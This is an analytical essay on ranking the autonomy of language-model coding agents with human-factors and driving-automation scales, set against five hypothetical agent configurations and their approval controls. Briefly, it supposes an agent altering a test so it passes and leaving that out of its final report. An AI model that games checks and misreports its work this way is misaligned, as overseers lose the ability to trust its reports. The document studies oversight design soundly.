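# Defining levels of autonomy for language model agents with human factors scales

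## What a scaffolded agent is, and five test cases

A level of autonomy is a rank on an ordered scale of how much a machine decides and does without a person. Engineers drew up the best-known early scale in 1978 for undersea robots, and aviation, process control and driving later got their own. Language model agents are the newest candidates for ranking. In these systems, a model such as Claude or GPT edits files, runs commands and keeps working on a task for minutes or hours. Their ranks could be based on several different kinds of facts about them, and identifying those facts requires knowing how the systems work.

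### From model to agent

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. If it writes a command to delete a folder, the folder stays unless other software runs the command. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it inputs, runs the commands it writes, stores its memory and determines when it stops. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which can act in an environment such as a code repository.

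The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool ...". A program can meet one definition and fail the other, because OpenAI's depends on how little the user has to do and Anthropic's on what directs the work.

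Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents for *Inside the Scaffold* and found that their scaffolds offered between zero and 37 tools, which are operations the model can request, such as reading a file. Rombaut argues that the most fundamental difference between scaffolds is what drives the loop. In Aider, the user picks the files and starts each round of edits. In two other agents, a fixed program calls the model at set points. In nine of the 13, the model chooses the next step.

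### One cycle of the loop

When the model does choose, the loop looks much the same across vendors. The scaffold begins each cycle by assembling the input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the input's contents for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal: general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the permissions in force, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder, and finally the request.

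The model then returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this shell command". The model cannot run anything itself, so the scaffold checks each request against its rules and runs those that are allowed. Anthropic's developer guide *How the agent loop works* describes these rules as a list of tools that run without approval, a list of blocked tools, and a mode that covers all other tools. If the rules block a request or a person refuses it, the run continues. The model receives the refusal as the tool's result and usually tries another way or reports that it could not proceed.

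Approval is only one of the controls at this point. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of the Codex documentation, distinguishes the approval policy, which sets when the agent must stop and ask, from the sandbox, a walled-off environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. A separate setting determines whether a person or another model answers the agent's requests.

Once the command has run, the scaffold appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same arrangement for its Copilot agent, with exactly one model call per iteration. The scaffold therefore holds the memory of the run. When the conversation outgrows the model's input limit, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary, which can affect control over the agent. Anthropic's documentation of permission modes warns that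 an instruction like "don't push" can disappear if the summary drops the message that contained it.

Something has to end the run. Anthropic's guide follows a request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts:

1. The model requests the test command. The scaffold runs it and returns three failures.
2. The model requests the source file and the test file, and reads both.
3. The model requests an edit and then a second test run, in which all three tests pass.
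4. The model writes a sentence reporting the fix and requests no tool. The absence of a tool call ends the run.

A developer can also limit the number of turns or the money spent. With a limit of two turns, this run would have stopped before the edit. By default neither limit applies, so the length of a run depends largely on when the model stops calling tools. Bolin notes that it could make hundreds of calls before then. Anthropic counts each round trip between model and tools as a turn, while Bolin counts everything between the user's message and the final answer as one turn, so "ten turns without a person" would mean quite different things in the two products.

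### Four words that come apart

Automation means that a machine does work a person would otherwise do. Autonomy, as a working definition, is the extent to which a system decides and acts without human involvement. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. For software, this capacity depends heavily on the tools it has. Capability is what a system can accomplish, regardless of what it is permitted to do.

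A code formatter that tidies a file whenever the programmer presses a key fully automates a chore but has almost no autonomy, since it acts only on command. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives examples that distinguish autonomy from agency and capability. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it processes sums in the background all day without supervision. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask the user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy than the calculator agent. An agent with excellent benchmark scores has high capability but low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

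Feng and colleagues conclude from cases like these that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from capability. Lassiter and Bent instead treat autonomy as one of five dimensions of "agenticness", along with interaction with the environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. By their definition, more autonomy makes a system more of an agent.

The working definition of autonomy is also ambiguous because it combines deciding and acting. A nightly backup script acts with nobody around but decides almost nothing. Whether it counts as highly autonomous depends on whether deciding or acting matters more.

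### Ordinal scales

Levels of autonomy form an ordinal scale, one of the four types of scale that the psychologist Stevens distinguished in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). Nominal scales only name things, ordinal scales put them in order, interval scales add equal steps, and ratio scales add a true zero.

The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is a standard example of an ordinal scale. One mineral ranks above another if it scratches it, and the ranks run from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. *From Ordinality to Quantity* points out that the difference between 7 and 8 is not the same as the difference between 3 and 4. The scratch test cannot reveal this because it yields only an order. Other methods, such as the Vickers test, put hardness on a ratio scale, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. Survey answers pose a harder problem.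 *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) observes that we do not know whether "strongly agree" is as far from "agree" as "agree" is from "neutral". Levels of autonomy are usually short verbal descriptions, so they seem closer to survey answers than to mineral hardness.

Suppose a level 2 agent waits for approval before every command, a level 3 agent waits only before commands that change something, and a level 4 agent never waits. In a session of 40 commands, 30 of which only read files, going from level 2 to level 3 removes 30 approvals, and going from level 3 to level 4 removes ten. The second step removes fewer interruptions, but it greatly increases the damage an unreviewed mistake could do, because the ten remaining commands are the ones that change something. The level numbers don't reflect these differences, so an average level across a company's agents means very little,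 as does the claim that one product "gained two levels" while another gained one.

An ordinal scale needs a way to rank items, though. The scratch test ranks minerals by hardness, but an equivalent test for agents has to be defined.

### Three candidate definitions

A structural definition bases autonomy on the scaffold's code, tools, permissions and settings. A role-based definition bases it on the role the designers leave for the user, and a behavioural definition bases it on what the running system does or can finish.

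### One task, five configurations

A test in a software project fails, and a coding agent has to fix the fault and merge the change into the main version that the rest of the team builds on. Every configuration uses the same project, sandbox and credentials, and the credentials allow the agent to merge. The configurations differ as follows.

| Case | What picks the next step | What approves a command | Model |
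|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nightly pipeline | A fixed script | Nothing, and nobody is present | Model A, at three set steps |
| 2. Loop with approval | The model | A person, every time | Model A |
| 3. Loop without approval | The model | Nothing | Model A |
| 4. Loop with a stronger model | The model | Nothing | Model B |
| 5. Orchestrator | The model, which also starts sub-agents | A second model | Model B, plus a reviewer |

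In case 1, a script calls the model once to find the faulty lines, again to write several candidate patches, and a last time to choose among them. The script then runs the tests and merges the patch if they pass. The closest real system is Agentless, which Rombaut describes as a chain of ten stages with no feedback between them, in which the model never executes a command. Unlike case 1, Agentless picks its patch by majority vote and has no nightly merge. The case 1 pipeline would count as an agent under OpenAI's definition, since it does the job on the user's behalf, but not under Anthropic's, since the model directs nothing.

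Case 2 gives the model one tool, a command line. This is enough to read, search, edit and run code, and Rombaut notes that mini-swe-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, does all four through a single tool of this kind. A person sees each command, including the merge, and accepts or refuses it before it runs. The Manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes close, stopping before most, but not all, edits, shell commands and network requests.

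In case 3, somebody changes the approval setting to turn off approval prompts. Codex has a policy named "never" for this, and Claude Code has a mode named "bypassPermissions". Real products seldom let the user turn off every prompt. Anthropic keeps a list of actions that no mode approves automatically, and in "bypassPermissions" the user can turn off the prompt for only one kind, dangerous deletions. Case 3 ignores such exceptions.

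Case 4 keeps the tools, permissions and person's role from case 3 and changes only the model name in a configuration file. Model A might give up or change what the test checks so that it passes, while Model B might trace the fault to another file and fix it. Inspecting the scaffold would not reveal this difference. Rombaut complains that earlier studies of agents' action logs gave different agents different models, so no one could tell whether the scaffold or the model caused a difference in behaviour. Cases 2 and 3 therefore use the same model and differ in one setting, and only the model changes between cases 3 and 4.

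Case 5 changes two things at once. First, the main agent becomes an orchestrator that splits the job and starts sub-agents, perhaps one to find the fault and one to write the patch. Codex CLI gives its model tools to start, instruct and close sub-agents, and limits how deeply they can nest. Second, another model becomes the approver. In the version of Codex CLI that Rombaut read, a separate model scored the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100, and the scaffold blocked any call that scored above 80. Claude Code's reviewing model checks a sub-agent's assignment before the sub-agent starts, its actions while it works, and its work and report at the end.

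According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions with the reviewing model switched on. By default, that reviewer blocks the merge of any change that no human has approved, so case 5 assumes the team has configured it to allow merges once the tests pass. Claude Code also goes back to asking a person after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Case 5 has no person to ask, so a blocked action stays blocked and the run continues, as in Claude Code's non-interactive runs.

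Almost anyone would rank case 3 above case 2. Ranking case 1 against case 2 is much harder, because nobody watches the pipeline, but its model chooses none of the steps.

### Who would use a level

A developer could use an agent's autonomy level to decide what to test. Feng and colleagues suggest examining long-term planning more closely in agents that mostly run alone, and examining how agents that work alongside a user judge when to ask. Levels would also help in combining agents from different makers, because a system made only of agents that wait for orders would get nothing done.

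Users need to know when they must step in. Lassiter and Bent report a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Some also hesitated to give the agent instructions because they were unsure how far it would go in carrying them out. Labelling an agent with its level of autonomy might help if the label described the user's role in terms the user understood.

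A regulator, whose legal texts may already define AI partly by its autonomy, needs a claim that an outsider can check and that stays true after the product ships. Feng and colleagues propose that a third party test the agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever any of these changed, so the move from case 3 to case 4 would require a renewal even though the user's part stays the same.

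## The ten-level scale and the four stages of automation

A developer or regulator who wants to assign a level of autonomy to a coding agent could borrow a scale from human factors, the field of engineering that studies how people work with machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed one such scale, with ten levels, for undersea robots. It appears in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms, written under a US Navy contract.

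### Supervisory control under the sea

In the 1970s, divers were reaching the depth limits of the human body, and many commercial divers were dying in the North Sea. A teleoperator, a vehicle with sensors and arms that a person controls from a distance, removed the danger but made the work clumsy. The operator saw little in murky water, had less dexterity than with bare hands, and often saw the result of a movement late. Fixed automation helped only with jobs that were the same each time, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do a one-off job alone.

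Supervisory control is a compromise in which a person watches and gives occasional orders, while a computer runs the motors and sensors between orders. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, add that the computer "itself closes a control loop", meaning that it reads the sensors and corrects the motors without waiting for the person. A thermostat does this once somebody has set the temperature.

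The person and the computer can share control or trade it. When they share control, they work on the same task at the same time. For example, an operator might steer an underwater vehicle's arm towards a pipe while the computer holds the vehicle steady against the current. When they trade control, the person hands over a whole task and can take it back later.

SUPERMAN, a system under development in the same MIT laboratory, shows how trading worked. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator moved the arm through the positions it would need and stored them with a few commands. The resulting program gripped the nut, turned it half a turn and pulled. If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the program repeated the turn. Afterwards the operator could run the whole job by pressing one button and regain control at any time by pulling the control stick.

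Coding agents and their users also mostly trade control. The user hands over the failing test and waits. In case 2, the loop with approval, control returns to the user before every command.

### Ten levels in two versions

The scale ranks the ways a person and a computer can divide a decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) contains a shorter version that differs from the original in several places.

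| Level | 1978 version | 2000 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does everything up to handing the job over for execution | The human makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the human decides whether to do it | The computer suggests one action |
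| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it | The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports | The computer acts and always reports |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports if asked | The computer acts and reports only if asked |
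| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports if it decides to | The computer acts and reports only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | The computer decides everything and disregards the human |

A tool that lists several fixes and recommends one is at level 3 in the 1978 version and level 4 in the 2000 version. Both versions of the lower levels are still used. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on satellite ground systems, follow the 1978 division. The aviation safety library SKYbrary gives a third wording, in which a computer at level 3 ranks the options by priority. A claim that a product is "at level 3" therefore means little unless it specifies which wording it uses.

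The original table also had much more than one sentence per level, with separate columns for what the human did and what the computer did, and arrows showing how the work passed between them. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) lists the functions in those columns as "gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells". At level 5, for example, the computer gets the options and selects one, the human approves it, and the computer starts the action. At level 8, the computer gets, selects and starts without the human, and tells the human afterward only if asked.

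The one-line version dropped this sequence, so it no longer shows who prompts each step. At level 2 of the original, the computer could fetch options because the human had requested them. In the later wording, the computer "offers" options, which describes both a coding assistant that answers when asked and one that interrupts.

Level 10 changed more, because the 2000 version no longer mentions deciding whether there is a job to do. Under the 1978 version, an agent that looks through a project, decides which faults are worth fixing, and reports whatever it considers worth mentioning is at level 10, because it makes that decision. Under the 2000 version, the same agent fits level 9 just as well.

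Level 1 also changed. In 1978 it included cases where a person made every decision and left only the execution to a machine, like the SUPERMAN operator with the nut program. A code formatter that runs when the programmer presses a key would also fit. The 2000 version of level 1 excludes the formatter because the computer does the work, and the higher levels do not suit it either because the computer suggests nothing. A single ranking is a poor fit for any machine that does much of the acting but very little of the deciding.

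Shneiderman (2020) objects to putting human control and computer autonomy at opposite ends of a single scale. He treats them as two dimensions and wants designers to aim for high levels of both. Adding a reliable undo button to case 3, the loop without approval, would give the user more control without changing how much the agent does by itself. Case 3 would therefore keep the same rank on the ten-level scale.

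### Four stages, each with its own level

The ten levels mostly concern choosing and carrying out actions, but machines also help people gather and interpret information. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has four levels rather than one.

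Air traffic control, one of the paper's main examples, shows how the stages differ:

1. **Acquiring information.** Radar collects aircraft positions. Electronic flight strips, which replace the paper slips that controllers use to keep track of flights, can list aircraft by priority. The computer sorts the information, but the controller can still see all of it.
2. **Analysing information.** When two runways converge, controllers have to imagine where one aircraft's approach will cross another's. A display aid can project one path onto the other, so that they no longer do this in their heads.
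3. **Choosing an action.** If two flight paths conflict, a computer can suggest a change of course. The controller remains free to choose another, which puts this stage at level 4 in the 2000 version.
4. **Carrying it out.** Once a controller has decided to pass an aircraft to the next sector of airspace, a single key press completes the transfer.

A workstation with all of these aids would have moderate automation in the first stage, somewhat more in the second, little in the third and a lot in the fourth. Calling it a level 4 system would describe only the third stage. Averaging the levels of the four stages would be no better, since the levels are ordinal.

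The model was a design tool. A designer proposes a level of automation for each stage and first asks how it would affect the people using the system, since automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how harmful a wrong decision would be. For future air traffic control, the paper favoured high automation of the first two stages, if it proved reliable, and much more caution in automating the choice of actions when mistakes could be dangerous. By the same reasoning, a coding agent could search and analyse freely while a person decided what to merge.

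### Levels in process control

In process control, operators keep pressures, temperatures and flows within limits at plants such as refineries, smelters and power stations. Kaber and Endsley complained that designers tended to automate whatever a computer could do and leave the operator with the rest, which was mostly watching. People who only watch tend to notice faults late and lose the skills they need to deal with them. Kaber and Endsley cite a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine. The crew did not realise anything was wrong until the autopilot failed as well, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet.

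They proposed that designers choose a level of automation deliberately, by listing the functions in a job, breaking them into tasks, and matching each task to the abilities of the person and the computer, both in normal operation and during failures. This method needs a list of possible divisions of labour. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, supplied ten and tested them with thirty people in a simulation. Every level assigns each of four functions to the human, the computer or both. The functions are monitoring (scanning displays to see the system's state), generating (producing options or strategies), selecting (deciding on one) and implementing (carrying it out).

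| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
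| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

This scale separates generating options from selecting one, two steps that the four-stage model combines. However, moving up a level sometimes returns work to the human. From level 7 to level 8, the computer takes over selection, but the human again helps generate options. The steps from 3 to 4 and from 6 to 7 also return some work to the human. Whether level 8 is more automated than level 7 depends on whether selecting options matters more than generating them, which can't be determined from the table.

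Three choices for each of four functions give 81 combinations, so the ten levels also leave out most possible systems. One missing combination is case 2, in which the model generates the options, the model and the user choose one together, and the scaffold carries it out. Level 6 differs because the user helps generate options, and level 7 differs because the user does all the selecting. Case 3 fits level 9 if its user watches the run and level 10 if the user doesn't, although the software is the same.

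Nuclear regulators needed something that covered many different control-room systems. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, prepared guidelines for staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who review how operators interact with automation. They described automation along six dimensions, of which level is only one:

- **Level** is how much of an activity the machine performs.
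- **Function** is the kind of work it performs: detecting problems, assessing the situation, planning a response, carrying it out, or managing the operator's displays.
- **Process** is how it turns inputs into results, for example through a control algorithm or a set of logical rules.
- **Mode** is one of several ways of performing the same function. A satellite navigation device plans different routes for drivers and pedestrians, but the level of automation is the same for both.
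- **Flexibility** is whether the division of work can change during use, either because the operator changes it or because some condition triggers the change.
- **Reliability** is how well the automation does its job. For an alarm, this includes both missed problems and false alarms.

The word "mode" has a different meaning in coding agents. Switching Claude Code from Manual mode to "bypassPermissions" changes who approves actions, so in the nuclear vocabulary it changes the level.

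O'Hara and colleagues adapted their levels of automation from a five-step scale by Billings, a researcher on aviation automation. The steps are, in order: manual operation, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception and autonomous operation. Under operation by consent, operators direct the automation and approve its actions. Under operation by exception, the automation does everything, except that operators must approve critical decisions in specified circumstances. Under autonomous operation, operators watch and provide backup "if necessary, feasible, and permitted". The later levels for driving automation include a far more detailed version of this condition.

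### The five cases on both scales

The table below uses the 2000 version of the ten-level scale. The four-stage model has no numbered steps for gathering or analysing information, so "high" means the machine does the work without waiting for anybody, and "medium" means a person has to approve it.

| Case | Ten-level scale | Acquiring | Analysing | Choosing | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
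| 1. Nightly pipeline | 7 or 8 | High | High | High | High |
| 2. Loop with approval | 5 | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| 3. Loop without approval | 7 to 9 | High | High | High | High |
| 4. Loop with a stronger model | 7 to 9 | High | High | High | High |
| 5. Orchestrator | 7 to 9 | High | High | High | High |

Case 2 is the easiest to rank. It is at level 5, because the model proposes a command and the scaffold runs it if the user approves. The profile also shows that even gathering information needs approval, since the user has to accept each command that reads a file. None of the cases is at level 6, which would require something like a countdown before each command runs.

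The pipeline in case 1 is at level 7 if it emails a report every morning, and level 8 if someone has to open its log. Levels 7, 8 and 9 are harder to apply to the coding agent in case 3, because they differ only in how the computer reports, and the agent reports in several ways at once. Its run always ends with a message to the user, as at level 7. The full record is available to a user who looks for it, as at level 8. The model also decides what to mention in the closing message, as at level 9. If the agent altered the test to make it pass, the log would contain the edit even if the message left it out.

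Case 5, in which a second model approves or blocks each action, does not fit either scale well because both assume one person and one computer. From the main agent's side, this resembles level 5 with a machine in the human's place. But because no human approves anything, the system rates 7 to 9 on the ten-level scale, the same as an agent with no reviewer.

The ten-level scale ranks the pipeline (case 1) above the loop with approval because nobody approves the pipeline's actions. The four-stage profile gives the same ranking. However, neither distinguishes between a fixed script choosing the next step and a model choosing it, and the comparison seemed hard because of that difference.

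Four of the five cases have the same profile, though the nuclear dimensions can separate some of them. Case 1 differs from case 3 in process, since a script directs case 1 and a model directs case 3. Case 4 may differ from case 3 in reliability, if the stronger model fixes faults that the weaker one misses. But O'Hara and colleagues treat process and reliability as independent of level. In their terms, replacing Model A with Model B could make an agent much better at its job without making it more automated.

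### Where agents do not fit

Engineers developed these scales for systems whose functions they could list in advance. A coding agent's list is much less stable, and the agent can move between levels from one action to the next. If the user in case 2 changes the approval setting so that only commands that modify something need permission, commands that only read files will run at level 7 or above, while the rest stay at level 5. A developer could label the whole agent by the level of most of its commands or by that of its riskiest ones, and the two labels would differ.

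The four-stage profile removes this difficulty when the permission rules follow the stages. Here, acquiring information is fully automatic and choosing a change needs approval, so the profile describes the agent better than either number. The profile fails if the agent may edit files freely but must ask before merging, because editing and merging both belong to the last two stages. A command can also belong to several stages. Running the tests, for example, provides information but also executes the project's code, which might delete files or write to a database.

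Operation by exception comes closer because it covers a system that acts alone on most things and asks about a few, but it does not record which few. No single level covers changes over time either, such as Claude Code's return to asking a person after three blocked actions in a row. O'Hara and colleagues found the same problem in control rooms. A computerised procedure might normally carry out a sequence of steps by consent and then stop, but operators sometimes want to control each step themselves, which moves it down to shared operation. Their flexibility dimension records that such changes can happen, and a reviewer then has to assess every level the system can reach.

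A plan with hundreds of steps is harder to describe with either scale. The ten levels and the four stages both describe a single passage from information to action, but an agent makes that passage repeatedly, and its early choices shape later ones. Suppose the user in case 2 approves 200 commands one by one. Around the tenth, the model concludes that a date-handling library is at fault and starts replacing it throughout the project. Each later command looks reasonable given this conclusion, so the user accepts them all. Every command is at level 5, but nobody approved the decision to replace the library, because the model never presented it as an action.

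A user might also approve a written plan at level 5 and then let the agent carry it out at level 7. Applying the four-stage profile to each command does not solve this problem, because 200 commands would produce 200 profiles and no description of the plan. Separate profiles for the plan and the commands would help, but someone would then have to decide which of the model's many intermediate choices count as part of the plan. Such problems are one reason some researchers have proposed replacing levels with an account of how people and machines depend on each other throughout a job.

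The scales also do not record who sets the subgoals, the intermediate aims on the way to finishing a task. Supervisory control assumed that people could set them. Sheridan and Hennessy's workshop concluded that such systems "can never be completely closed", since the human supervisor must be able to set subgoals. With SUPERMAN, the operator decided that the nut had to come off before it went into the box, and the computer only detected when the nut was free. In case 3, the user asks for a repaired and merged project, and the model decides whether to look for the fault in the test or the code, which file to examine first, and how much checking is enough. The user could interrupt with a subgoal but does not have to. In case 5, the orchestrator writes subgoals for its sub-agents, and no person is present to change them.

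Endsley and Kaber's generating function comes closest to capturing this, because it includes forming strategies to reach a goal. The four-stage model has no separate stage for it, so a profile does not resolve this difficulty. If a user gives the case 3 agent one narrow subgoal at a time and checks each result before giving the next, the agent is at level 7 or above. If a user gives the case 2 agent a single broad goal and then approves each command, the agent is at level 5. The ten-level scale ranks the first agent higher, even though its user makes more of the decisions that direct the work.

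## Levels that depend on operating conditions and fallback

The ten-level scale and the four-stage model describe a machine that is working as intended, but they don't cover the conditions in which it can work or what happens when it fails. A car that steers itself well on a dry motorway and badly in snow would have the same rank in both places. The levels for driving automation use operating conditions and what happens after a failure as criteria.

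SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the driving levels as standard J3016. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2026), dates from September of that year. It has new one-line descriptions of the levels, with a warning that these are not the definitions. The full definitions in the previous edition (SAE International, 2021) explain how the levels work. Both editions define a level by the roles that the designers expect the person and the automation to play.

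### Driving task, operating conditions and fallback

The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to events, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling. It excludes strategic decisions, such as whether, when and where to travel. Watching the surroundings and responding to events are together called "object and event detection and response". For example, when a ball rolls into the road, the driver recognises it, prepares to brake and then brakes.

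To be above level 0, a car's automation has to perform part of this task on a sustained basis, which includes responding to outside events. Conventional cruise control holds a speed whatever the car in front does, so a car with no other automation is at level 0. A car with only automatic emergency braking is also at level 0, because the system intervenes for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged.

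Operating conditions, or the operational design domain, are the circumstances a function is designed to work in. They can include road types, weather, speed, time of day and visible lane markings, and the function works as designed only when all of its conditions hold. One of SAE's examples is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only in daytime and on specified roads.

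Fallback is the response to a fault that stops the automation from doing its part, or to the vehicle leaving its operating conditions. A person may continue driving manually. Otherwise, the person or the automation brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. If a radar sensor fails at level 3, the car signals the person to take over while it keeps driving at a lower speed for several seconds. At level 4, the car must be able to reach a safe stop by itself. It might pull onto the shoulder and call for help.

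Some cars also stop in their lane if the person ignores the request. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy, not fallback, because it happens after the automation has switched off or broken down.

### Four questions and six levels

Four questions determine the level.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road and responds? | Who takes over? | Are conditions limited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
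| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3 | System | System | Person, on request | Yes |
| 4 | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | System | System | System | No |

At level 1, the system either steers or controls speed. At level 2, it does both, but the driver watches the road and corrects the system's mistakes. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a guide for the general public, explains that anyone who is supposed to pay attention is still driving.

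At level 3, the system watches the road too. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a summary by the US road safety agency, describes this as "system drives, you must be available to take over upon request". At level 4, the system also performs the fallback, so the person can sleep. Level 5 removes the limits on operating conditions, except for conditions that a skilled human driver couldn't handle either, so a level 5 car could still pull over and wait for a blizzard to pass.

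Unlike the other three questions, the fourth concerns operating conditions rather than the person's role. SAE acknowledges that the two are independent and that it combined them for simplicity. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks reached level 4 decades ago, while a level 3 system for open roads in bad weather needs much better technology. An accurate description therefore has to give both the level and the conditions.

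SAE also insists that its levels are nominal rather than ordinal, so level 4 is not "better" than level 3. This is only partly convincing. The levels do not rank systems by quality or by the difficulty of the job, but they do have an order, since each step gives the system more of the work or removes a limit.

The SAE standard avoids the word "autonomous". In robotics, the word referred to systems that could make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. SAE prefers "cooperative" for a vehicle that depends on outside communication for important functions. A coding agent that sends every request to a model on a vendor's servers would also be cooperative in this sense, even if it rarely consulted its user.

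### What has a level, and who assigns it

In driving automation, a level applies to a feature, which is a particular function in particular conditions. One car might have level 1 cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, a level 3 system for traffic jams, and a level 4 valet system that parks the empty car. The car operates at the level of whichever feature is in use. By this rule, neither Claude Code nor Codex as a whole has a level. Claude Code's Manual and "bypassPermissions" modes would be separate features, so a label would have to name the mode.

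Features can also combine. Slides that SAE International presented in 2017 applied levels to the set of all functions a driver can engage at the same time, regardless of which system provides them. This matters for coding agents because one setting might let an agent edit files without asking, while a separate tool merges any change that passes the tests. Each has a limited effect alone, but together they come close to case 3, the loop without approval.

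The manufacturer assigns the level based on what the system is designed to do. SAE considers it impossible to specify a complete set of tests for a level, so poor performance does not automatically change a car's level. A level 5 car remains at level 5 even if it cannot handle a particular road, and a level 4 prototype remains at level 4 while a test driver supervises it. A person who falls asleep in a level 3 car is still its "fallback-ready user", because the term describes the person's role in the design.

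Replacing Model A with Model B, as in case 4, therefore leaves the level unchanged unless the developer also changes the user's role. The seller assigns the level, and a buyer cannot infer from it how well the agent works. An outsider can still check some of what the level implies. Features at levels 3 and 4 are supposed to monitor their operating limits and not run outside them. A tester could run an agent outside its stated limits and see whether it stops. If the agent has no way of detecting those limits, the seller has described the design incorrectly.

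### The dispute over level 3

The main criticism of level 3 is that it lets people stop watching and then relies on them when the car needs help. Kaber and Endsley's warning about people who only watch a machine applies even more strongly here, since the user of a level 3 car does not have to watch. Sheridan, a co-author of the ten-level scale, published a critique of the level 3 definition with Inagaki in 2019. SAE International's own magazine called the classification as a whole "perpetually controversial" in *Amending the Automated-driving ‘Constitution’* (2021), and *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews its evolution and the criticisms of it.

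The standard distinguishes being receptive from monitoring. People can notice a fire alarm without watching it, and level 3 requires only this kind of receptiveness. Responding to an alert in the car is harder than noticing it, because the person has to understand the traffic and regain control, possibly within seconds. In July 2026, SAE issued *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification*, a procedure for examining test drivers in fallback skills, which suggests that taking over well requires training.

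Defenders also point out that J3016 is a vocabulary. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* credits it with establishing common terms for engineers and later extending them to human roles and remote assistance. The standard imposes no requirements, and calling a feature level 3 does not imply that it is safe. This answers the complaint that SAE endorses level 3, but it does not show that people can perform the fallback role that level 3 assigns them.

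The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association with an interest in selling such features, argues that level 3 could reduce fatigue and stress. Some features might let people read, send emails or watch a video while staying available to take over. These benefits require the inattention that worries the critics, so the dispute is largely about whether a distracted person can take over in time.

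China is keeping level 3 and regulating it. The final text of its first mandatory safety standard for levels 3 and 4 is now public, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). Huang (2026) reports in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* that the draft would make the carmaker liable while a level 3 function is active. This would give carmakers a strong reason to avoid relying on people who cannot respond in time.

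### Two schemes from robotics and aviation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework for unmanned systems, such as drones and ground robots, has three axes: mission complexity, environmental difficulty and independence from humans. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2005 guidance, under which a fully autonomous system accomplishes its mission "within a defined scope, without human intervention".

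An airport shuttle and a driverless taxi can both be at level 4 in J3016, but the shuttle would score lower on NIST's axes for mission and environment. The same axes could separate cases 3 and 4, which are equally independent of humans. If Model B can repair faults in a large, unfamiliar project and Model A can manage only small ones, case 4 would score higher for mission complexity. Scoring this way makes autonomy depend partly on capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate, and requires someone to rate the difficulty of software projects.

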